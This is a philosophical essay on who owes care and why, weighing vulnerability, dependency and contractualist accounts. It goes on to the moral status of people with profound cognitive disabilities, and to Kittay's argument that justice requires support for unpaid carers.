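If past benefits don't explain duties to care, the present situation might. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1985 that duties to friends and family are special, because we owe them to particular people, but that they come from those people's vulnerability to us rather than from our choice. He treated the duties of husbands, parents and grown children as examples of a wider duty towards anyone our actions could harm.

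Kittay likes how relational the vulnerability account is, but she thinks dependence explains the duties better. As Chadha-Sridhar explains the difference, someone depends on me if she has a need that I, perhaps only I, can meet, and she is vulnerable to me if what I do could harm her. A farmer in another country may be vulnerable to what I buy at the supermarket without depending on me for daily care.

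Engster objects that Goodin never says why anyone should care about other people's vulnerability. Chadha-Sridhar makes the same objection using David Hume's point that we can't infer what someone ought to do from what is the case without a further premise. For example, the fact that my mother can't reach the tap doesn't by itself imply that I should bring her a glass of water.

Goodin can supply the missing premise by saying that people ought to protect those who are vulnerable to them. But vulnerability is too common to always create a duty of care. A man who has fallen in love with a colleague who barely knows him is very vulnerable to her. She ought not to be cruel to him, but she doesn't owe him care. Vulnerability also doesn't always determine who should act, since a child with a fever is vulnerable to everyone in the house.

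Kittay's example of a bleeding stranger seems to avoid these difficulties. If I come across someone bleeding and no one else is around, my presence puts me in a unique relation to that person that "calls forth" an obligation to help. It is clear who must act, but less clear what "calls forth" means. It could mean that my presence creates the obligation, but Chadha-Sridhar thinks this is false and contrasts the case with a request. If someone asks me to eat oranges every Friday, the request gives me a reason I didn't have before. The bleeding stranger gives me no new reason, because I already had a reason to help people in desperate need and have now met one. The example is also unusually simple because only one person is there to help. If two people come along and one is a doctor, the duty falls mainly on her, and being there no longer explains much about who must act.

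Collins begins with the general duty. Under her dependency principle, someone who is sufficiently able to help another person with an important interest, without too great a burden, has a strong duty to do so. The philosopher Sarah Clark Miller similarly derives duties to care from Kant's principle that we should help others. Philosophers call this a natural duty, meaning one that people have simply because they are moral agents and not because of a promise or a role. The duty to help supplies the premise that Goodin left out and explains why we are obliged to help the bleeding stranger.

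The ability to help does not explain why I owe more to my own child than to yours. Chadha-Sridhar points out that the richest person in the country could meet many of my daughter's needs better than I can, with hardly any sacrifice, but it is neither his job nor his right to bring her up, and I would object if he tried. Collins says that dependency relationships generate responsibilities, but on Chadha-Sridhar's reading, she leaves unclear how they do so if the duty comes from the ability to help.

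### A dormant duty and the tie that triggers it

Chadha-Sridhar's solution combines a general duty with a particular relationship. Everyone has a natural duty to meet other people's compelling needs when the burden is reasonable, but in most cases the duty lies dormant until a relationship of dependence triggers it.

The idea of a trigger comes from the philosopher David Enoch. When the local grocer raises the price of milk, he gives you a reason to buy less. You already had a reason to buy less if the price went up, and he triggers it by raising the price. In the same way, a pedestrian who steps into the road gives a driver a reason to stop only because drivers already ought to stop for pedestrians.

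Chadha-Sridhar limits the natural duty to compelling needs, meaning those that will cause the person significant harm if nobody meets them. Nobody has to buy anyone a luxury handbag, but a passer-by who throws a loaf in a bin in front of a famished child deserves blame. The duty also no longer applies when helping would leave the helper significantly worse off. Getting wet is not enough to excuse someone from a rescue in a pond, but a carer whose employers can no longer pay her has no duty to keep looking after their sick daughter for free.

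Two kinds of tie can trigger duties. Some are accidental, like the tie to the bleeding stranger. Others exist because social or legal norms make certain people responsible for certain others. Chadha-Sridhar thinks societies need such norms to solve an allocation problem. Suppose a hungry child lives near three adults who could each feed him. Each assumes one of the others will do it, or asks why he should be the one, and the child gets nothing. Norms that make parents responsible for their own children prevent this. Social and legal norms also cover ties that people choose. If a woman meets a disabled man on a dating site and later moves in with him, their neighbours can hold her responsible if he has no food in the house, though before they met she owed him no more than any other citizen did.

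Chadha-Sridhar's final condition is that a tie triggers no moral duty if it results from a system that shares out care in an excessively unfair way. If a society's laws required women to care for men but not the other way round, for example, a woman who refused would deserve praise.

This is the most complete of the accounts, but a trigger seems too simple to explain how relationships affect our duties. It can activate a duty, but it can't make it larger. Yet a father should give up years of sleep and a good part of his income for his child, and nobody thinks he must do this for a stranger he finds in the road. Chadha-Sridhar grants in a footnote that people in very close relationships may have to bear very heavy burdens. That is surely true, but it means that the relationship affects how much we owe as well as whether the duty is active.

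It is also unclear what the three adults owe the hungry child if their society has no norm about who feeds him. On Chadha-Sridhar's account, the general duty does not become a specific one until somebody solves the allocation problem, which seems to allow all three to leave without feeding him. It would be better to say that each must make sure somebody feeds him, and must do it himself if nobody else will.

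The condition about unfair systems applies to the system, not to the history of a particular relationship, so it doesn't excuse a man from caring for a father who beat him if their society shares out care quite fairly. The limit on burdens may excuse him, but only if caring for his father would leave him much worse off, which doesn't seem to be his whole complaint. The condition also requires a way to tell when a system is excessively unfair, which contractualists claim to have.

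### Who owes care to an ageing parent

Suppose Joan is eighty-three and has had a stroke. She can't cook, wash or keep track of her pills. Her daughter Ellen lives ten minutes away, her son Peter lives abroad, and a healthy retired man lives next door. Can Scanlon's test show that anyone owes Joan care, and that her children are the ones who should provide it?

Contractualism can show that someone has a duty to care for Joan. If nobody had to do anything for old people who can't look after themselves, she would go hungry, fall and probably die early. A different principle would require everyone who is able to contribute a share, in time or taxes, to the care of such people. This would burden each contributor, but none as heavily as the first principle burdens Joan. As with the World Cup viewers, it makes no difference that there are millions of taxpayers and one Joan. So she can reasonably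 reject the first principle, and nobody can reasonably reject the second as long as each share stays moderate. Contractualists can therefore derive the natural duty without adding it as a separate premise.

So far the duty falls on the man next door as much as on Ellen. Sharing the duty this way could leave Joan like the hungry child, with several people each waiting for another to bring lunch. She therefore has a strong objection to any arrangement that makes nobody in particular responsible for her. Others can object to being given that responsibility, but their objection is weaker than hers if there are limits on what the responsible person must do. The test therefore requires that somebody be responsible for her.

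Choosing that person is more difficult, though the test does rule out some answers. Ellen can reject a rule that gives the job to daughters and spares sons, because it burdens her on account of her sex when a rule that ignored sex would serve Joan just as well. The man next door can reject a rule that gives the job to whoever lives nearest, because he could lose years of his retirement over where he once bought a house. But Ellen didn't choose her mother either, so the difference between her and the neighbor can't be a matter of choice.

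One possible difference is that Ellen knows what her mother likes to eat and what frightens her. This counts as a proper reason in Scanlon's theory, because anyone in Joan's state would do better with someone who knew them. But who that person is depends on luck, and a home help who has come for five years may know Joan better than Peter does. Another possible difference is that Joan brought Ellen up. Ellen may well owe her gratitude, but she could owe visits and kindness for that reason without also having to bathe Joan and empty her bedpans.

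The reason that most clearly singles out the children is what their society expects of them. If everyone expects children to see to their parents' care, Joan will have made no other plans, and her neighbours will have made none for her. Customs differ, however. *Non-contractual Society* mentions societies that put heavy pressure on grown children to return their parents' care. Held also quotes the gerontologist Elaine Brody, who said in 1986 that in survey after survey 80 to 90 per cent of old people did not want to be a burden on their children. Someone who says this may still hope that the children will come, but the finding suggests that parents have reasons to object to a rule that leaves everything to the family.

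A country could have trained public carers cook for people like Joan and wash them, and expect children only to visit. If the carers were good, Joan would have no serious complaint about who did the cooking. An arrangement that relies on children, with firm limits and help from the state, might pass Scanlon's test too, in which case the test does not determine which arrangement to adopt. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* that where several principles would pass the test and a community generally follows one of them, it is wrong to ignore that one merely because it is inconvenient.

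So contractualism only partly explains why Ellen is the one who owes Joan her lunch. The test of reasonable rejection excludes unfair ways of assigning the job, and it explains why Ellen is bound once a fair practice has assigned it to her, but it doesn't select Ellen; the practice does. Scanlon's position is close to Chadha-Sridhar's in this respect, though he can say more about what would make the assignment unfair.

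Held would probably find this a strange account of why a woman should look after her mother. It treats being Joan's daughter much like being assigned a shift. Contractualists can improve on it, because parents want more from their children than practical help. Suppose that a principle allowed grown children to lose touch with their parents as soon as the public carers arrived. Joan would lose something that no carer could give her, while Ellen and Peter could fairly easily phone her on Sundays and occasionally check how the carers treat her. They owe her at least that in either country, and here it does matter that she is their mother.

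This argument assumes that Joan's children matter to her in a way the man next door does not, but it doesn't explain why the tie between parent and child is worth having. Held could fairly say that contractualists have started from people who are already related after all. But they have not given up the test, because the tie is not always enough to support the duty. If Joan had beaten Ellen throughout her childhood, Ellen could reasonably reject even the phone calls, and the town would have to send someone else to look in on her mother.

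## People who cannot give or demand justifications

Since her stroke, Joan can still tell Ellen that she is lonely or that a home help was rough with her. A newborn can't do this, nor can a man in the last stage of dementia, and some adults have never been able to. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* (Vehmas and Curtis 2017) quotes a World Health Organization description of people with profound intellectual disability, which says that they can hardly understand requests, communicate at most by very rudimentary signs, and need constant help.

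If an act is wrong because nobody could justify it to others, it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a person who will never understand a justification. If a nurse leaves a profoundly disabled woman in a wet bed all night, the woman's parents and the hospital both have a complaint against the nurse. But a contractualist who could point only to those complaints would miss the main one, which is that the nurse has wronged the woman herself. That would be true even if the woman had no family and the hospital didn't care.

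The answer may differ among people who lack the ability to weigh reasons. The baby will acquire it and the man with dementia used to have it, but the woman in the wet bed has never had it and never will.

### Who makes the principles and whom they protect

Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theorists conflate the question of who designs a society's basic principles with the question of whom those principles are for. In the traditional story these are the same people, since those who leave the state of nature agree on rules for living with one another. Anyone who can't take part in the agreement has to hope that the others will look after him later, out of kindness or because one of them is fond of him. But people can also design principles for those who have no part in designing them, as they do when they make laws to protect babies.

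Beaudry, in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, finds the same confusion in Kant and Rawls. Kant held that we owe beings respect for their own sake only if they can make moral law for themselves, and Rawls remarked that those who can "give justice are owed justice". Gauthier can hardly avoid the confusion, because he bases morality on a bargain for mutual advantage.

Rawls's parties don't know who they will turn out to be, but they represent people who will cooperate fully with others throughout their lives, so they have no reason to insure against a severe disability that nobody they represent will have. If he told them instead that they might be severely disabled, they would surely insist on good care. Rawls knew that his assumption left people out. He thought the question could wait until the main theory was in place, and wondered whether "we simply lack the ingenuity" to extend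 it.

Nussbaum objected to leaving some people until later, because the principles that the parties choose first shape a society's schools, hospitals and labour market. Anyone considered later has to fit into institutions that others designed for themselves. She starts instead from a list of things that every citizen should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, forming attachments and playing. A society owes each citizen enough of these, whether or not they contribute anything. *Frontiers of Justice* therefore argues for a different kind of theory, though *From contracts to capabilities and back again* (2008) proposes that Scanlon's contractualism could be reconciled with hers.

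Her criticism applies less directly to Scanlon, because his theory has no founding agreement from which anyone could be absent. His test protects people who could reasonably reject a principle, so it seems to leave out anyone who can't reject anything. But the test doesn't depend on what anyone actually accepts or rejects, so one person can work out objections on behalf of someone who can't.

### Whom Scanlon's theory covers

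In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon considers several places where the boundary of morality might lie. Each group is smaller than the one before:

1. beings for whom things can go better or worse
2. those among them that are conscious and can feel pain
3. those that can also hold what he calls "judgment-sensitive attitudes"
4. those that can also make the particular judgments that moral reasoning requires
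5. those with whom we would gain by agreeing to restrain ourselves

Gauthier's morality covers the last group. Scanlon thinks the capacity for judgment-sensitive attitudes is what matters. *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (Elmore 2021) explains that these are attitudes for which it makes sense to ask someone's reasons, including beliefs, intentions, hopes and fears. We can ask a man why he is afraid of flying, and his fear may ease when he sees the accident figures, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify a toothache.

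Scanlon thinks there is a serious moral objection to hurting animals, because pain is bad whoever feels it. But he distinguishes wrongness in this broad sense from the narrower part of morality his theory is about, which covers what we owe to each other. On his view, someone who torments a cat for fun does wrong in the broad sense without wronging the cat.

The woman in the wet bed can hold few judgment-sensitive attitudes, perhaps none. Scanlon still counts her among the beings we can wrong, because he says these include at least all those of a kind that is normally capable of such attitudes. Babies are the same kind of creature as adults, since infancy is a stage that adults have passed through. The same reasoning covers the man with dementia, who held beliefs and hopes for seventy years. Scanlon adds that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give people who will never have the capacity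 the same status as other humans. We should treat them according to principles that they could not reasonably reject if they could understand the question.

The nurse or the hospital can ask that question by imagining a trustee who considers what the woman could object to. Nobody has to appoint this trustee. Scanlon brought up trustees when he considered whether contractualism could cover animals, and Elmore reads him as using them for severely disabled humans. If a hospital wants a rule that lets nurses leave wet sheets until morning, the trustee considers what the rule would do to someone in the woman's position, who would lie in the cold for hours and might develop sores. He then compares this with the burdens the alternatives would place on others. A nurse who has to check the bed every few hours will have a more tiring shift, but this is far less of a burden than sores, so the trustee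 can reasonably reject the rule.

### How a trustee would know what to object to

The philosopher Matthew Talbert, as Elmore reports, points out that contractualists already treat ordinary adults as something like their own trustees. They ask what a person would have good reason to object to if she thought carefully, which may differ from what she says. Using a trustee for someone who cannot give or demand justifications is therefore less of an exception than it seems.

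A trustee needs to know what his ward has reason to want. This is fairly easy with a baby, who needs food, warmth and affection now and will have an adult's interests later. It is harder with a man with dementia. Suppose he refused on principle to eat meat for fifty years and now reaches for his neighbour's bacon at breakfast. A trustee could object to giving him bacon because it overrides his lifelong convictions, or to taking it away because he is enjoying it and no longer remembers them. Scanlon's test can weigh the man's objections against other people's, but it doesn't settle which of these two objections is his. Care ethicists face the same difficulty, since they can learn what he wants today by paying close attention to him, but not how much his earlier wishes should count.

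The phrase "if they were able to understand" creates a difficulty in the case of the profoundly disabled woman. A woman who could follow an argument about hospital rules might well want a job, a vote and a home of her own, and she might find it humiliating to have strangers wash her. None of that shows what the actual woman has reason to want. To be useful, the trustee has to imagine her with only the ability to object added, and her needs and pleasures unchanged.

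A trustee for someone who can't speak for herself can learn her likes and dislikes only from people who know her. Perhaps she goes stiff when someone lifts her from behind and relaxes when the radio is on. Scanlon's test counts generic reasons, so her liking for the radio can't decide which principles are right. But anyone in her position would have reason to want carers who notice such things, which supports a principle requiring them to notice. Here contractualism depends on care ethics for its information, because the trustee would be guessing without someone like Noddings's one-caring.

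To judge how heavy his ward's burdens are, the trustee may also need a standard for how well her life is going. McMahan, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, discusses people whose psychological capacities and potential are no greater than those of animals such as chimpanzees. If we compare such a person with what is normal for humans, she is badly off even in the best home, because she will never enjoy deep mutual understanding or pursue a difficult goal. McMahan thinks this standard gives strange results. Infants lack those goods too, and most of us don't think they are badly off. If we instead compare people only with others of the same age, we can no longer say that a very old man's decline is a misfortune, since decline is normal at ninety.

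McMahan suggests comparing how well a person's life goes with how well it could go for her. Justice would then require that she do as well within her range as the rest of us do within ours. This gives others a reason to make her life as good as it can be. But if her range is narrow, a small improvement may be enough to count her as well off, and a hospital may then do no more for her.

The trustee often doesn't have to choose between the two standards, because bedsores and boredom are bad on either one. The choice matters more when, for example, a hospital must choose between an expensive therapy that would slightly widen what the person the trustee represents can enjoy and one that would help someone else a good deal.

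### Whether the trustee explains the wrong

A care worker loses patience with a resident who can't speak, and pinches him. A trustee acting for the resident would reject a principle that allowed this, because pinching hurts. But then the pain seems to explain why the pinch was wrong, and the trustee merely reports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a utilitarian objection to using trustees for animals. On that view, hurting animals is wrong because they suffer, and saying that a trustee would complain adds nothing to that explanation.

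The contractualist can reply that the same is true of people who can complain. If the care worker pinches a professor, the professor's reason for objecting is also that it hurts. Scanlon identifies the wrongness of an act with the fact that nobody could justify it to people, given the features that lead them to object, and not with those features themselves. Anyone who finds this roundabout for the resident should find it roundabout for the professor too, so the criticism applies to contractualism generally and not to trustees in particular.

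Pain alone also doesn't settle whether an act is wrong. A dentist's needle may hurt the resident more than the pinch did, and he may understand it no better. His trustee can't reasonably reject the injection, because an abscess would be much worse. So the trustee must both report the resident's pain and compare the burden on him with the burdens that would follow if people acted differently.

A harder question for Scanlon is why the justification should matter. The resident can't take part in the mutual recognition that Scanlon thinks justification makes possible. The care worker can do her half by treating him only in ways she could defend to someone speaking for him. People sometimes show similar one-sided respect to the dead, for instance by keeping a promise to them that no one else remembers. But the relation Scanlon values is mutual, so he needs to say more about why half of it is worth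 having.

Elmore thinks the trustee also misses bonds of affection. He argues that a man who kicks his own dog wrongs her partly by betraying the bond they have built up, and that much the same holds for humans who can't reason. He appeals to a test Scanlon proposed in 2017, based on the remorse we feel when we wrong a person and know that someone has an objection we can't answer. Elmore reports that when he shouts at his dog over something trivial, he feels he has wronged her and tries to make up for it with petting or a treat.

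A care worker may sincerely apologise to a resident who can't understand a word, which suggests she thinks she has wronged him and not just caused him pain. But when other people feel no such remorse towards animals, Elmore attributes this to cultural bias. He may be right, but he needs independent grounds for saying so, or he is counting the feeling as evidence only when it supports his view. A bond also can't fully explain the wrong, since a stranger who pinched the resident would wrong him too. Elmore allows for this by saying that the capacity to form relationships creates duties even where there is no relationship yet.

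### Why humans and not other animals

People with cognitive disabilities have long been test cases in arguments about animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that if we may not experiment on humans who lack self-consciousness and practical reason, lacking these abilities can't be enough to justify experiments on animals. Scanlon therefore has to say why the woman in the wet bed gets a trustee and a chimpanzee does not.

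Scanlon leaves animals out for two reasons. A trustee for an animal could object only to its pain, and the wide sense of "wrong" already covers that. He also thinks that humans, including disabled humans, have a different status. In his view, our relation to other humans gives us a reason to justify ourselves to them that we don't have with animals, and it isn't prejudice to think so.

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, treats Scanlon's grounds for that status as two separate arguments and rejects both. One is that the woman counts as a reasoner, although she can't reason, because she belongs to a kind whose members normally can. McMahan replies that a trait typical of a group isn't part of the nature of a member who lacks it. He imagines that all humans are born with original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, except for one person whom God made without the sin and who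 has never heard of Jesus. A just God would not send that person to hell because humans are normally sinful. Such appeals to what is normal for a kind seem attractive because we usually make them to raise someone's status, but the example shows how odd they look when they lower it.

McMahan's example is a problem for what Scanlon says about people who will never weigh reasons, but not for what he says about babies, since most of them will in fact come to do so.

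The other argument appeals to the woman's relation to us, as someone born to human parents. McMahan accepts that some relations create duties. Parents owe their own children more than they owe other people's. But such a duty binds only those who stand in the relation. If Martians landed and had moral duties, they would have no reason of this kind to treat the woman better than an animal with similar abilities. They might have to leave her alone for our sake, as one ought to leave a neighbour's pet alone. But if they harmed her, they would wrong us rather than her, and a contractualist needed to explain how someone could wrong the woman herself.

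McMahan also doubts that belonging to the same species is a morally important relation. It isn't close or personal like the tie between parent and child, and it doesn't rest on shared values, because the woman can't share ours. He thinks it most resembles belonging to the same race, which is also a matter of ancestry and genes. Most people now regard racial loyalty as a poor reason for treating anyone better. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, maintains that there are more plausible ways to understand the importance of species than McMahan allows.

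A reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't help Scanlon here. The reply is that our duties to animals differ from our duties to one another because we can't meaningfully justify ourselves to animals, but we can't meaningfully justify ourselves to the profoundly disabled woman either.

The simplest solution for a contractualist is to give trustees to all creatures that can suffer. Talbert and Elmore think it arbitrary to use trustees for humans who can't reason but not for animals. Scanlon says his theory permits this extension, though he does not adopt it, and he admits that someone who tortures an animal may think he should feel guilty towards the animal itself. The extension would secure the woman's standing through her own capacity to suffer, regardless of who her parents were or which planet her visitors came from.

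The extension to animals would also require farmers to defend their treatment of pigs to trustees, who could point out that pigs are probably about as intelligent as dogs. Many people will see this as an objection to the extension, though others will see it as an objection to the farms. Either way, the extension doesn't threaten the woman's status, because it raises the status of animals without changing hers.

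### Kittay on social relations

Kittay's "At the Margins of Moral Personhood" (2005) rejects an assumption behind much of this argument, that a person's moral standing must come from her own psychological capacities. Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that social relations can give someone moral standing. By a social relation she means a place in a network of relationships that get their meaning from social practices. The people in such a relation don't have to respond to each other, since a mother who has died is still somebody's mother.

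Kittay counts being human as a relation of this sort. Martinič quotes her as saying that "as humans, we are indeed a family". McMahan had compared the preference for our own species to a virulent form of nationalism, but Kittay rejects the comparison. A mother who puts her daughter before a stranger's dog isn't usually motivated by hostility to dogs.

She also doubts that anyone can say with certainty that a particular human being has the mind of an animal, or even say what this means. McMahan answers in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* that the brain of a fetus develops gradually. A fetus that has just become conscious has lesser capacities than an adult chimpanzee in every respect that seems relevant to moral status, and an injury or a genetic defect could stop its brain from developing further. This shows that there could be such a person, but not how many there are or that philosophers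 can identify them. Kittay observes that some people with severe cognitive disabilities clearly appreciate music. McMahan concedes that if no animal can do so, these people may fall outside his category, though he questions whether a love of music affects moral status. Vehmas and Curtis estimate that if his arguments covered just half of those with profound intellectual disabilities, they would concern about 50,000 to 75,000 people in the United States.

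McMahan's comparison with race applies to Kittay as well as to Scanlon, because a tie of birth among billions of strangers isn't much like a family. His Martians are also a problem for her, since they don't belong to the human family. Vehmas and Curtis, who follow Kittay, try to answer both objections. They think most people with profound disabilities are persons in their own right, and the others get equal status from their relation to the human community. They compare this with a great painting, which is more valuable than an atom-for-atom copy because of its relation to the artist. Everyone has reason to recognise this value, including people who never met the artist. If a relation can give a person value in the same way, the Martians would have to respect the woman too.

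On their account, the relation is social as well as biological. The child has human parents, people bring her up, and her community treats her as human. Unlike Scanlon, they also require that she be able to receive this treatment, which takes at least some consciousness and some capacity to fare well or badly.

Paintings are a doubtful guide because they can't be hurt. A more serious worry concerns people whom no community has accepted. If a woman gives birth to a severely disabled baby and leaves him in a doorway, and the neighbours refuse to treat him as human, he seems to lack the relation that would give him full standing. But he needs protection more than almost anyone. Kittay could say that he is still some mother's child and that the neighbours ought to take him in. If this is true simply because his mother was human, McMahan will ask again why ancestry matters. If it is true because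 the baby is cold and hungry, his standing comes from what can happen to him, and the same things can happen to a puppy.

*Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* argues that Kittay's and McMahan's theories are not enough to support their conclusions, and that these conclusions really rest on deeply held convictions about who our moral equals are. Most people are surer that it is wrong to leave the baby in the doorway than they are of any theory about why. But convictions about who our moral equals are have often been wrong, so it still matters whether they can be justified.

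Kittay's account seems strongest as an explanation of special duties. Sesha's mother owes her things that no stranger does, because Sesha is her daughter. The account explains less convincingly why a stranger may not hurt Sesha. The fact that Sesha can suffer and enjoy things explains this better, and a trustee can object on that basis without mentioning her family.

### Three attempts to widen the contract

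Cynthia Stark (2007) proposed changing Rawls's cooperation-based theory to include severely disabled people. In Rawls's theory, people settle the principles of justice first and design a constitution later, when they know more about their society. Stark would keep the assumption that everyone cooperates fully while the parties decide how to divide what cooperation produces, but drop it at the constitutional stage, when delegates set the minimum each citizen receives. The delegates would then have to allow for citizens who can never work, and would set a minimum that met their needs. Beaudry objects that Rawls's framework permits a principle of need at this stage but gives no reason for it. The reason seems to come from benevolence or a duty to humanity, which Stark would have to bring in from outside the contract.

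Christie Hartley (2009) keeps the idea that justice holds among people who contribute, but she counts more things as contributions. One of these is what she calls engagement, which is roughly the ability to respond to other people and take part in relationships with them. A woman who can't speak but smiles when her brother comes into the room gives him something and helps shape their relationship. This describes many disabled people's lives more accurately than the view that they only receive. But it makes standing depend on responsiveness, so it leaves out the people who respond least, such as a man who shows no sign of knowing that anyone is there, even though he can still feel pain.

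Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers (2005) start from mutual advantage, the least promising basis, and Beaudry thinks they make the best case anyone has made from it. They argue that a society depends more on a general climate of trust than on separate exchanges. If people keep their commitments to someone who can neither reward nor punish them, observers have good evidence that they are fair and become more willing to cooperate with them. On this argument, severely disabled people help to create trust partly because they are so easy to exploit.

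Beaudry replies that "trust" means two different things here. Cooperation among strangers may need only confidence that others will behave predictably. A disabled woman who trusts her carer trusts that he has her interests at heart. A town could have plenty of the first kind of trust and little of the second if its shopkeepers and customers always paid their debts but its care home treated its residents badly.

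In Beaudry's view, philosophers who propose such repairs already assume that severely disabled people belong to society, and then look for a contribution that would entitle them to belong. He would keep contract theories for the relationships they suit and describe our relationships with people like the woman in the wet bed as caring or fiduciary, meaning that one party must act for the other's good. He admits that this leaves the problem of deciding between claims that come from different relationships. A night nurse faces such a decision when four patients ring for her and the woman down the corridor, who can't use a bell, has been lying in wet sheets since midnight. Concern for the patients in front of her will tend to keep her with those who rang, but asking what a trustee would object to gives her a reason to check on the woman first.

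## What is owed to those who do the caring

Unlike a night nurse, many people who look after a disabled child or a frail parent have no set shifts and no wage. A society could look after every dependant well and still leave these carers poor, exhausted and at someone else's mercy. In *Love's Labor*, first published in 1999, Kittay (2020) argues that theories of justice designed for independent equals overlook this harm.

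### How looking after someone makes a carer dependent

Kittay starts from what she calls inevitable dependency. Everyone is helpless as a baby, and most people need care again when they are ill, injured or very old. Kittay (1995) argues that customs can make these needs lighter or heavier, but no culture lasting more than one generation can escape them. She distinguishes them from the dependence that social arrangements produce, such as a rich woman's dependence on her maid. Reform could end only this second kind, so somebody will always have to do the work of care.

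Care work shapes how carers think. A mother whose baby has a fever at three in the morning may not notice until breakfast that she is ill herself. Kittay says that a carer needs a "transparent self", one that sees her charge's needs before her own. She thinks a carer may have to postpone meeting her own needs but should not have to sacrifice them. The description fits best when the dependant can neither wait nor explain what is wrong. It is less accurate for a paid nurse, who can think about her sore feet while she turns a patient and still do it well.

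Someone who cares for a dependent full time can't easily earn a living. Suppose a woman leaves her job to look after her disabled son, and the family lives on her husband's salary. Her son depends on her because of his disability, and she depends on her husband because her care is unpaid. Hers is a secondary dependency, which Kittay analyses using the economist Amartya Sen's idea of a cooperative conflict, in which two people both gain by staying together but want different terms. Each person's bargaining strength depends on their "breakdown position", or how they would fare if the arrangement ended. If this couple separated, the husband would keep his salary, while his wife would have a son to look after, no wage and a long gap in her working life. She will therefore probably put up with terms she dislikes.

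She also can't threaten to stop working. Unlike a strike by factory workers, which hurts their employer, hers would hurt her son first.

Reiheld (2015), in *Just Caring for Caregivers*, collects evidence on unpaid carers in the United States, about two-thirds of whom are women. Federal law allows employees up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave a year to look after a relative, but about 40 per cent of workers don't qualify. Only 23 per cent of those looking after an old person had done so for less than a year, and 15 per cent had done so for ten years or more. Reiheld also cites a study of elderly people caring for a husband or wife, in which carers who reported strain had a death rate over four years 63 per cent higher than the comparison groups. The researchers concluded that strain was a risk factor in its own right, although failing health may also make caring more of a strain.

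### What Kittay rejects in Rawls

Nussbaum, who reviewed *Love's Labor* for The New York Review of Books, thought Kittay was right to focus on Rawls, because he wanted to stop accidents such as class and sex from giving people an unfair start. Having a parent who needs constant care seems to be the same kind of accident.

Kittay first criticises Rawls's account of the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make justice both possible and necessary. Rawls follows Hume here, and Edenberg (2023), in *Dependency Care in a Politically Liberal Society*, summarises the conditions as moderate scarcity and moderate benevolence. Kittay would add dependency, because every society contains people who can't look after themselves, and the people attached to them want things for them as well as for themselves. A theorist who omits dependency is likely to assume that families have already arranged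 care before questions of fairness come up.

Kittay distinguishes two readings of Rawls's assumption that citizens cooperate fully over a complete life. On the strong reading, every citizen does his share at every stage of life, which nobody does. On the weak reading, people may be dependent at times as long as they do their share over a lifetime. The weak reading allows for infancy and for Joan's old age, but not for people who will never be able to work. It also treats Joan's last years as a gap in her own cooperation, although they are years of work for Ellen. According to *Kittay’s critique of Rawls*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes, Rawls defended universal health care as a way of getting people back to work after an illness. That does little for a relative who gave up work to nurse the patient.

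Rawls describes free persons as "self-originating sources of valid claims". Their demands count in their own right, unlike a slave's, which count only if his owner makes them. Kittay doubts that this describes a carer. When the mother of a disabled boy asks his school for a ramp, her claim comes from his needs rather than her own plans, and she may not feel free to drop it. A defender of Rawls could reply that a solicitor also makes other people's claims all day and still has claims of her own. But a solicitor can hand a case to a colleague and take time off. The mother's claims compete with her son's for the same time and money, and she usually has to decide between them herself.

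To compare how well off people are, Rawls uses a list of "primary goods", which people need whatever else they want. The list includes liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions that support self-respect, but not care. Rawls ties the list to two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life, and neither has much to do with looking after anyone. Nussbaum adds that he measures people's relative position by income and wealth alone. By that measure, a banker's wife who gave up her career to nurse their son is one of the best-off people in the country, but she would lose that position if her husband left her.

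Kittay also objects to Rawls's idea of reciprocity, on which people who do their part in a common scheme receive a fair return from others who do theirs. Ellen cares for Joan, who will never be able to do the same for her. If only the person who receives a service owes a return for it, nobody who can support Ellen has a duty to do so.

Most of these criticisms concern parts of Rawls's theory that Scanlon's lacks. Scanlon has no list of primary goods, and he doesn't require anyone to cooperate for a lifetime before they can object to a principle. A carer can object that a principle deprives her of sleep, income or independence. Kittay is still useful to a contractualist, because she gives a fuller account of what the carer has to object to. Someone who counted only the hours of work would miss that the carer can't safely quarrel with the person who pays the rent.

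### Doulia and a further principle of justice

After a birth, a doula looks after the mother so that the mother can look after the baby. Kittay adapts the word to name a principle, doulia, which requires the wider society to support carers as a doula supports a mother. In a passage Reiheld quotes, she says carers are entitled to conditions that let them give care "without the caregiving becoming a liability to one's own well-being". Joan, whom Ellen cares for, doesn't have to repay her. Other people support Ellen, and if they became carers, others would support them. Kittay calls these links "nested dependencies".

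Kittay gives two reasons for the duty. The first is that everyone benefits from the work carers do. Reiheld develops this into a charge that employers free ride when they hire people on the assumption that somebody else is at home with the children. This argument faces the difficulties, already discussed, with treating care as a debt. Kittay's second reason is that everyone is "some mother's child", so if Joan is worth looking after, Ellen is too. This reason is stronger, because it would apply to Ellen even if nobody had ever looked after her properly. Scanlon can also accept it, since he too relies on equal moral status.

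To make room for doulia in Rawls's theory, Kittay adds a third moral power, the capacity to respond to vulnerability with care. She also adds care to the list of primary goods. People who have this good can count on care if they become dependent, on support if they have to look after someone else, and on another person to take over the care of their dependants if they no longer can.

The first of Rawls's two principles of justice guarantees equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off. Kittay considers whether the second principle might cover dependants and their carers as the worst-off, but she also proposes a third. Roughly, people should receive care according to their need and give it according to their ability, and institutions should support those who give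 it.

The part about ability needs a limit. Parents often teach girls, but not their brothers, to notice what others need. If people owe care in proportion to how good they are at it, a woman raised this way owes more than the brother who was never taught. Doulia would reduce what she loses by caring, but she would still do most of the work. Kittay's answer, in a proposal that Reiheld cites, is public programmes to teach care, especially to boys and men.

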